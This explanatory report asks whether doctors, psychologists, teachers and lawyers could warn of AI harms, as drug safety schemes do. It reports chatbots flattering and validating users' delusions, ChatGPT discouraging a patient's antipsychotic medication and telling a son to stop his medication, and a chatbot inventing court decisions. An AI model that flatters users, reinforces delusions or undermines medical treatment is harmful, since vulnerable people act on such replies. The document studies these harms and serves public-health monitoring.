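# Clinicians and other frontline professionals as an early warning system for AI harms

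## What is early warning by professionals, and why might AI need it?

Early warning by professionals means collecting what doctors, teachers, lawyers, social workers and people in similar jobs notice about the harmful effects of a product, and getting it to someone who can change the product or restrict its use. These frontline professionals work directly with patients, pupils, clients or families, so they often meet a person after the harm has happened. Medicine has had organised schemes of this kind since the 1960s. AI products have mostly come into use without one, and it is unclear whether professionals' observations could reach AI companies and regulators early enough to matter.

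### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

The medical schemes go back to thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. On 16 December 1961 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. McBride wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had recently seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. He asked whether any readers had seen the same.

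According to an account from Sydney University Press, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz had already found that 41 of 46 mothers whose babies had phocomelia (missing or severely shortened limbs) had taken a thalidomide preparation early in pregnancy.

Lenz gave the dates in a 1992 lecture, excerpted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, an entry in an online dictionary of medical biography. The first child with thalidomide damage was born on 25 December 1956. Lenz first suspected the drug nearly five years later, on 11 November 1961, and telephoned Grünenthal on 16 November. The company withdrew it ten days after the call, "largely due to reports in the press", so the withdrawal came about two weeks after Lenz first suspected the drug. McBride's warning spread more slowly. By Lenz's account, McBride suspected the drug around the middle of 1961, but news from Australia reached the Liverpool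 office of Distillers, the British seller, only on 21 November, and accounts of the months in between conflict. The drug had left the British market two weeks before McBride's famous letter came out, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke notes in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*. The letter was still a useful warning elsewhere, because shops in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan went on selling thalidomide for months.

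The disaster led governments to build permanent channels for reporting such suspicions. The UK's voluntary Yellow Card scheme opened in 1964 to give early warning of possible hazards, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a press release from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. At first only doctors could file a report. Testing Treatments, a site about medical evidence, lists nurses, pharmacists and coroners among the groups who joined later, followed by patients and carers in 2005. Alison Cave, the agency's chief safety officer, says in *‘The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated’* that the scheme receives around 60,000 reports in an average year. It now also covers medical devices, which include some AI software but usually not general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Ten countries began pooling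 their reports through the World Health Organization in 1968, and the programme had 165 members by 2019, according to the history in *WHODrug*.

### The basic terms

The warnings McBride and Lenz gave by letter and telephone would now be called *spontaneous reports*, meaning unsolicited accounts of a suspected harm from people who noticed it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires four things before a report about a drug can go to a regulator: an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. McBride's letter would not have met these requirements because it describes no individual baby.

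An *adverse event* is harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The definition is deliberately loose because doctors would rarely report harm if they had to prove its cause first. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on mental health and conversational AI, applies the idea to chatbots, covering unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with their use. It argues that the popular label "AI-induced psychosis" implies more about causes than anyone has shown.

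When several reports suggest the same problem, they may amount to a *signal*. *What is a signal?*, from UMC, the centre that screens the World Health Organization's database of drug reports, describes a signal as a hypothesis that justifies further assessment and is typically based on more than one report. Analysts then judge how likely it is that the drug caused the effect. If the link looks credible, national regulators can investigate, reword the patient leaflet, issue a warning or take the drug off the market.

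*Exposure* is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Without it, nobody can turn a count into a rate. McBride had prescribed thalidomide liberally himself and was present at the births, so he had some idea how many of his patients had taken it and could compare 20% with 1.5% (though he printed no counts, and the numbers must have been small). Lenz's 41 out of 46 is strong evidence of a link, but it does not give the risk to a woman who took the drug, because it leaves out those who took it and had healthy babies. A psychiatrist who has seen five patients become delusional after heavy chatbot use has weaker evidence than either of them. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter estimates that hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots about their health. Among that many users, some will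 become psychotic by coincidence.

### From harm to action

For one person's injury to lead to protection for others, several things must happen. The injured person must see a professional, who asks about AI, suspects a link and reports it. Someone must then analyse the report together with similar ones, and someone with power over the product must act.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how much luck it can take to link a harm to AI. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said he took no medicines or supplements. His blood tests gave an implausible chloride reading, and after talking to poison control specialists, his doctors settled on bromism, or bromide poisoning, because bromide registers as chloride on the standard test. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams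 per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. Within a day of arriving he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He explained only as he recovered that he had read about the dangers of table salt, consulted ChatGPT, and spent three months seasoning his food with sodium bromide bought online.

The doctors identified this case through the man's blood chemistry. If he had acted on advice that left no trace in a laboratory test, they might well have treated a psychotic episode and never heard about ChatGPT. They never saw the conversation, but from the timing they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. That answer suggests what the patient may have read, though the doctors concede they will never know.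 By the time the case was published, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had moved on to newer models.

### Who sees what

Developers, the companies that build AI systems, have the records of users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of what can be learnt from them. In this study, Anthropic and academic co-authors examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for signs that the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and a privacy tool gave the researchers summaries instead of raw chats. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in about 5 conversations in 10,000, and that users had taken an action that was not truly theirs in about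 2 in 10,000.

The researchers regard these figures as a likely lower bound. Their method detects a harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, so it misses someone who sends a partner a message that Claude wrote, regrets it and never returns to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them and so had nothing to complain about. The severity ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one step of a human's rating, but the scale has only four steps. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has a similar limit. It reports a large fall in replies that missed the company's own standard for users in distress, but this figure doesn't measure how those users fared afterwards.

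Professionals see the outcome but usually have only the patient's account of the conversation, though patients occasionally share the chat log. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had come to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. In the log, ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that tools for digital resurrection were "emerging in real life". Her medical history showed lost sleep and a prescribed stimulant, both of which raise the risk of psychosis, so someone with only the log or only the medical history would have given a simpler explanation of her case.

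Even chat logs and treatment records together may not show whether chatbot use caused a patient's illness. Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, points out that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that was already developing. UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Researchers at Stanford SPIRALS also want companies to share anonymised adverse events with public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm.

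Regulators know only about the harms that somebody reports to them. In the UK, doctors submit Yellow Card reports by choice, but companies that sell medicines or make medical devices must by law report harmful incidents they learn of, as in many other countries. Reiter found no comparable duty for chatbots, and vendors treat their usage data as commercially sensitive. When writers for Psychiatric Times (2025) wanted to survey the harms, they knew of no systematic monitoring, so they searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) reports that a few months later, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *New York Times* about their experiences with patients' chatbot use, which were mostly bad. Lenz, too, thought newspapers had done most of the work in 1961. But newspapers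 have no duty to follow up each case, and they cannot count the patients who came to no harm.

### Products people use alone, and tools professionals use at work

The man with bromism was using a consumer product on his own. No professional chose it for him, and his doctors had no connection with the company behind it. This kind of harm is discovered only if somebody asks or the patient thinks to mention it.

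AI tools that professionals use in their own work cause different problems. Suppose a hospital buys software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, and the software occasionally leaves out an allergy. If a patient then receives the wrong drug and reacts badly, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. If a nurse catches the omission in time, it is a near miss. Here the professional can see the faulty output as well as the result, and the hospital, as deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), could count how many notes the software has written, which gives the exposure. But it is hard to recognise that the software contributed to the error. A nurse who sees a bad note may assume that a tired colleague wrote it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, neither patients nor staff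 may know when AI is influencing care, and many hospitals and clinics have no consistent way to tie a safety event to a particular system. The same fault can recur across many patients and look like unrelated mistakes. Unlike a doctor treating bromism, a doctor who signed the faulty note also has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting the error would reveal their own part in it.

### What professionals would catch and what they would miss

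Thalidomide's harm was unusually easy for clinicians to detect. Vandenbroucke attributes the discovery to the defect itself, which was visually striking and almost unheard of before the drug. The harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, was harder to spot. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites a trial that found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Applied to the drug's 80 million users, that rate gives about 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This estimate assumes that every user faced the same added risk as the trial's participants and may well be too high, but even a tenth of it would mean that doctors saw well over 100,000 of these patients, mostly without blaming the drug. Heart attacks are common and have many causes, and rofecoxib's users often had joint diseases that raise the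 risk anyway. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* concludes that insurance claims and medical records could have revealed the problem in 2000 or 2001, about four years before it showed up in spontaneous reports.

People can sometimes notice a harm even when it takes years to appear. Vandenbroucke also describes the case of diethylstilboestrol, a drug prescribed in pregnancy. Its link to a rare vaginal tumour came up because a young patient's mother, who had taken the drug two decades earlier, suggested it. The tumour was rare enough to make people look for a cause.

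By this standard, professionals should be good at catching AI harms that are sudden, severe and odd, such as bromide poisoning or a first psychosis in a person who talks mainly about what a chatbot has revealed. They will probably be bad at catching depression that deepens a little, a pupil who slowly stops thinking problems through, or a marriage that ends after months of one partner asking a chatbot who is right, because such things happen all the time without AI. Much of the harm may be of this kind. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development. Searching health records, as researchers in Denmark have done with psychiatric notes, does not depend on doctors sending reports. Reiter thinks this is probably the best way to get representative data, but the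 search finds only what clinicians thought to write down.

Some people never see a professional. Sharma and colleagues describe some of the users most dependent on Claude as consulting it before almost every action, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Some had dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, and others avoided such support even when Claude recommended it. If many heavy users behave like this, clinics will see too few of the people chatbots affect most.

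## What have clinicians seen so far?

AI-associated delusions are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The term describes what doctors see and is not a diagnosis. Newspapers usually call them "AI psychosis". They are a useful test of early warning because a psychiatrist predicted them in print before anyone had verified a case.

### From a hunch to published cases

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to report, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he calls the idea a gut feeling that came from trying the chatbots himself. He thought that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could unsettle vulnerable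 people, especially if it agreed with their far-fetched ideas, as Dolan explains in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025). In his invented examples, one patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot, and another had emailed Al Gore a plan to save the planet.

Chatbot users and, more often, their relatives then began writing to Østergaard about episodes that resembled his examples. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a complaint that a woman filed in March 2025 with the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. She wrote that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. The agency received seven complaints blaming chatbots for causing or amplifying delusions and paranoia.

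Press coverage began in May 2025. On 4 May, *Rolling Stone* ran a story that grew out of a Reddit thread, according to Mind Matters. A 27-year-old teacher had written there that ChatGPT was treating her partner as the next messiah, and many people replied with similar stories about their own families. In June, the *New York Times* reported that Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, lost touch with reality after asking ChatGPT whether the world was a simulation. The Star reprinted that article as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Between May and June, monthly views of Østergaard's earlier editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300.

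In late July, Østergaard finished a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), in which he called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments. Some clinicians already had cases. Over a few months in 2025, Keith Sakata, a trainee psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, treated 12 people whose psychosis-like experiences seemed closely tied to heavy chatbot use, according to a medical article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

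Clinical publications followed at the end of the year. A study of Danish psychiatric records came out as a preprint on 20 November 2025. In December, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described the UCSF patient with delusions about her dead brother. It was probably the first detailed case report by psychiatrists.

So the first clinical data appeared 27 months after the hypothesis and more than six months after the first big press story. By then OpenAI had already released an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, which Becker's Behavioral Health dates to October 2025. Published clinical evidence cannot have prompted that update, although clinicians may have influenced it in other ways. Clinicians proposed the hypothesis very early, but users, families and journalists were the first to make cases public.

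In a Danish case from 2025, a family brought a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness to a psychiatric emergency department. He had grandiose delusions and had contacted several prominent politicians that day. He told the staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but they didn't ask more about it. The chatbot continued to confirm his beliefs as he kept using it during his stay.

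About six months after leaving hospital, the patient read a Danish newspaper article about American cases. The newspaper had looked for Danes with similar experiences and found none, so he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the full chat log only after that, and the log also settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. His doctors published the case in August 2026, more than a year after they had treated him. When the newspaper was looking for Danish cases, psychiatric notes from another Danish region already contained 11 possible ones.

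### What staff wrote in the notes

Those 11 come from the November preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2025), by Østergaard and two colleagues. They took everyone who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, which gave them 53,974 patients and 10.7 million notes. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". (ChatGPT itself supplied the list of likely misspellings.)

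The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note separately, judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They decided that it might have in 38 patients, including, for instance, those who had used a chatbot to restrict calories or to look up suicide methods. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The rest had mania, obsessions, depression, anxiety or other problems, each in fewer than five patients. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as making sense of a diagnosis or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

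The search could find a case only if the patient or a relative mentioned the chatbot and a clinician recorded it using one of the search terms. It would have missed a note that a patient "talks to an AI all night", or one that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. Nobody systematically asked the patients about AI. The 126 patients are about one in 430 of the total, but the real number of chatbot users must have been far higher in a group with a median age of 27.

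For this reason, 38 out of 53,974 is not a rate of harm. Nor is 38 out of 126, because staff are presumably more likely to record a worrying use of ChatGPT than a harmless one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. The notes plausibly left out many other cases, but some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. From 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which excluded most of the eating disorders and suicidal thoughts that the Danish researchers counted. Of the 73 patients left after screening, 28 had used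 chatbots in a way that the raters thought had worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots without any apparent link to their illness.

The 28 affected patients make up 0.013% of everyone in the search. Bergson and colleagues think this agrees with OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, but the agreement means little because the two figures measure very different things.

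### What therapists report

When asked directly, clinicians can describe cases that they never recorded in their notes. The *New York Times* spoke to more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists for a January 2026 article. Over 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, a summary of the article. Others described patients whose isolation or anxiety had worsened. Many also mentioned benefits, including help with understanding a diagnosis and a place to practise skills.

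Two of the accounts include numbers. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in the past year, and found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number found in the search of Vanderbilt's records, which covered more than three years. The psychologist may see unusually many patients with psychosis, or the notes may have omitted many cases.

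Unlike the newspaper, which did not choose its clinicians at random, the American Psychological Association (APA) invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists to take a survey in April 2026. Only 1,242 answered, and the APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* gives the completion rate as 6.3%. Of those who answered, 77% had patients who discussed their use of AI, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional.

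According to the APA's release, 36% of psychologists had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had patients who were developing "distorted thinking or delusions". Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* gives the dependency figure as a share of the psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship, not of all 1,242 respondents. The 15% appears to have the same base.

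Neither account gives the size of this smaller group. Even if it included all of the 77%, only about 12% of respondents would have seen distorted thinking or delusions, and about 28% would have seen dependency. These are also percentages of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one affected patient counts the same as a psychologist with ten.

The low response rate adds a much larger uncertainty. Twelve per cent of respondents is roughly 140 people. If none of the psychologists who ignored the email had seen anything of the kind, the true share could be below 1% of those invited. That assumption is extreme, but the published figures don't rule it out.

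The same smaller group reported benefits more often than harms. Of these psychologists, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills. Feeling validated is an ambiguous benefit, though, since a patient with a growing delusion may feel validated too. Nearly all respondents (97%) agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce delusional beliefs or negative behaviour, but many of them may never have seen this happen.

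### Accounts from users, families and newspapers

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, uses a form on its website to collect accounts from people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses from August 2025 to early February 2026. Most of the research team works at King's College London, and the Human Line Project's chief executive is a co-author. After removing duplicates and answers with too little detail, the team had 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners or others.

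Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the accounts (55%) described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious.

The raters often disagreed. On whether an account described delusions, they gave the same answer 71% of the time before a third rater stepped in. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

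κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. Kappa was 0.52 for delusions, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39% of the accounts. It was 0.80 for sleep loss, which is easier to spot in a written account, but only 0.35 for whether the person was mentally ill for the first time. The low agreement on first illness is a limitation because those accounts would be the most useful for judging whether chatbots can harm people who were previously well.

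Users and relatives also reported different things. Relatives described a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised the beliefs as a sign of illness, in 60% of their accounts, compared with 22% of users' own. People without insight are unlikely to report that they lack it, so relatives may have noticed it more often. Relatives may also have written in about worse cases. But 21% of users wrote that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 1% of relatives, who would often not have seen the conversation.

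Some of the differences between relatives' and users' accounts come from the form relatives filled in. Isolation appeared in 84% of relatives' accounts and 31% of users', but the relatives' form had a question about isolation. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so only 9% of relatives' accounts mention a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users'. This probably also makes more of the cases relatives described look like first illnesses than actually were.

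Only 55 of the 185 accounts (about 30%) mention seeing a health professional, and 39 mention a hospital admission. Some people surely saw a doctor but didn't mention it. Still, if the true share is close to 30%, a warning system that relied on clinicians would miss most of the people who write to the Human Line Project.

News reports describe yet another mix of cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. They report suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61, or 57%. With only 36 cases, the 61 must be articles, so a suicide covered by several outlets is counted several times. Over half of the articles drew on chat logs or screenshots, but only one of 61 cited police or medical documents. Although Chung and colleagues searched back to November 2022, every article they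 included dates from September 2025 or later, so the review omits the earlier *Rolling Stone* story and *New York Times* article on Torres.

### Why the counts differ

| Source | What each count refers to | Who had to notice | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Patients | Staff, who then made a note | Delusions in 11 of 38 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with a psychotic disorder | Staff, who then made a note | 28 with psychosis that chatbot use had worsened |
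| American Psychological Association | Psychologists | A therapist who answered an email | 15% of a subgroup had patients with distorted thinking or delusions |
| Morrin and colleagues | Written accounts | A user or relative who found the form | Delusions in 102 of 185 |
| Chung and colleagues | News articles | A journalist | Suicide in 35 of 61 |

The kind of harm each source finds depends heavily on who notices it. Journalists look for deaths, and bereaved families sometimes approach them or go to court. A support group known for helping people with delusions will hear about delusions. Psychiatric staff see a wider range of problems, but only among people who are already patients.

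The records come closest to giving a rate, because the researchers know how many patients' notes they searched. They don't know how many of those patients used a chatbot, though, so they can't calculate a rate among users. The accounts and news stories don't come from a known number of patients, but they add details about the conversations that psychiatric notes rarely contain.

### How well does the sceptical reading hold up?

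The cases above, even if all accurate, don't show that chatbots do much harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might feed delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

One reason is reverse causation. Heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom, as Sarma pointed out. Counting cases doesn't help with this problem, but a chat log can show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. The Danish man uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT three months before his admission and asked for a psychological assessment. His delusions developed over the next four weeks as his use increased. That order is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, and both he and his psychiatrists believe it did. But he was also finishing a thesis while several close relatives were seriously ill, and his doctors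 admit that they can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case from London. A man in his thirties took a large dose of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours over six nights. The ChatGPT conversation he shared with his doctors began only after he took the drugs, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. ChatGPT told him that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication. Even if the drugs caused the illness, the chatbot seems to have interfered with his treatment.

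Another objection is that these patients were already ill and would have had delusions about something else. Delusions have often featured the technology of the day, and the review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* treats AI as the latest example. The 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use fit this explanation well, and the 28 whose psychosis got worse fit it to a degree. In that second group, Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Sakata, too, said that AI "was not the only thing at play" in his 12 patients, some of whom had lost a job or used alcohol or stimulants.

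But existing illness doesn't explain everything. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Perhaps people are especially vulnerable when a psychosis is just beginning, or perhaps staff ask new patients more questions and so hear more about chatbots. Doctors quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* add that chatbots differ from older technologies because they take part in the delusion and sometimes reinforce it. The London transcript is a clear example.

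Press attention may also have inflated the numbers. Østergaard thinks part of the rise in Danish notes about chatbots reflects greater awareness among staff. The Human Line Project opened its form after the press stories of spring 2025, and most of the harms with a known date began between April and September of that year. In April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. The product changes, the press coverage and the form all came within a few months, so the dates alone cannot show which of them mattered.

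The Danish records are harder to dismiss as a product of press coverage. The search period ended on 12 June 2025, less than six weeks after the *Rolling Stone* story, so coverage could have influenced only the last of the notes. The March complaint to the Federal Trade Commission also came before that story.

Few specialists seem to think "AI psychosis" is all hype. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 62% of the members who answered called the idea misleading but concerning, and under 9% called it overblown. However, fewer than 100 members answered, and people who join a society for digital psychiatry are not typical clinicians.

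Better evidence would need a comparison group. Østergaard wants experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its users. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes another planned search of patient records, which will look at how patients use chatbots as well as at possible harm. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatric staff routinely ask patients about AI. If staff asked everyone, the notes would also cover patients who use chatbots heavily and stay well, and researchers could compare them with those who become ill.

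## What do teachers, lawyers and social workers see?

Psychiatrists usually meet people after something has gone badly wrong. Teachers see the same pupils most days, whether or not they are in trouble. Lawyers meet people who have already decided to complain, and also see AI's mistakes in their colleagues' work. Social workers visit families in difficulty, and many now use AI to write up their visits.

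### Teachers

Schools have measured sexual deepfakes for longer than any other AI harm. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI, and some pupils have made sexual pictures of classmates this way. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, asked about deepfakes in a national survey in the summer of 2024. Langreo (2024), in *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?*, reports that 40% of high school students and 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake of somebody connected with their school that had circulated in the previous school year. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes all of these deepfakes as explicit, but Langreo's wording would cover any kind, so only some of them may be sexual.

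The gap between 40% and 29% suggests that pupils know about deepfakes that teachers never hear about, although the two groups aren't quite comparable because some of the teachers taught younger children. Pupils may keep quiet to avoid getting a classmate punished. In the same survey, 71% of teachers said that students caught sharing sexual deepfakes faced the police, expulsion or a long suspension. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at CDT, told Education Week (2026) that schools should tell pupils whom to report a deepfake to, as well as warn them about punishment.

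The Center for Democracy & Technology's next survey, *Hand in hand*, covered the 2024–25 school year and included questions about chatbots as companions. About 800 teachers, 1,000 high school students and 1,000 parents took part. According to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), 42% of the students said that they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship, and nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI.

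The words "or someone they know" make a large difference. Suppose that 1% of students have had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and that each student knows the private habits of 20 others. The chance that at least one of those 21 people has had such a relationship is

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19

or nearly one in five. The real share is probably above 1%, since teenagers don't tell 20 friends everything, but the survey can't show how far above.

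CDT also found that students in schools that use more AI face more sexual harassment and bullying and have more troubling interactions with AI, as K-12 Dive reports. This could mean that AI in lessons leads to trouble outside them, or equally that staff who use AI a lot are better at noticing what their pupils do with it.

Nobody seems to have counted how often a pupil tells a teacher about self-harm and mentions a chatbot. Such conversations may be uncommon. In a Common Sense Media survey described by Education Week (2026), the AI topic teenagers most often discussed with teachers was when they may use it for schoolwork. Teachers also rarely see what a chatbot wrote. Monitoring software can show a school some of what pupils type on school devices, but not what they type on their phones at night.

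Teachers have one advantage over clinicians, which is that they can notice slow, ordinary-looking changes that a hospital would miss. A teacher who sees a class of 30 for a year can notice that one pupil has become withdrawn, or no longer tries a problem before asking for the answer, and can compare that pupil with the other 29. But 86% of the students in CDT's survey had used AI that year, which weakens the comparison. A teacher would have to know which pupils use it heavily, and for what.

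### Where a school's concern goes

Schools are used to passing on worries about children. In England, every school has a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who handles concerns about pupils' safety. The draft staff summary of the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2026) requires all staff to know who the lead is and to follow the school's procedures.

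Suppose a 14-year-old tells her form tutor that she talks to a companion chatbot for most of the night, and that it is the only one who understands why she cuts herself. The tutor tells the safeguarding lead the same day. The lead talks to the girl, usually calls her parents, and may refer her to a health service or the council's social workers. If somebody has committed a crime, the lead calls the police. These people can help the girl but can't change the chatbot. They have little reason to record which product she used, and pupil privacy limits what the school could pass on. So the information normally goes no further than the lead or the agency that takes over her care.

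Recent guidance mentions AI much more often, but it hasn't changed this route. Peters (2026), in *KCSIE 2026*, tells teachers that under the new edition, schools are expected to consider AI risks, but that this isn't a completely new duty. HCR Law's *Keeping children safe in the age of AI* explains that school policies must now cover deepfakes, emotional dependency on AI tools and "cognitive offloading" (letting AI do one's thinking). The safeguarding lead must also understand the school's filtering and monitoring systems, and SWGfL, an online safety charity, advises schools to put this in the job description.

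One rule in HCR Law's account connects schools with a product regulator, the MHRA. Any app that offers pupils mental health support must be MHRA-regulated, and safeguarding leads should check that it is. A fault in such an app could therefore be reported through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. But the rule doesn't cover the companion chatbots that pupils choose for themselves, or a general-purpose chatbot on a 14-year-old's phone.

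In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims of sexual deepfakes a more direct remedy by requiring social media companies to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a verified request. But the request goes to the company that hosts the image, so the developer of the app that made it may never hear of the case.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent these, complete with names and quotations (usually called hallucinations). In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

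This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in the spring of 2025. It had 116 cases from 12 countries that May (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

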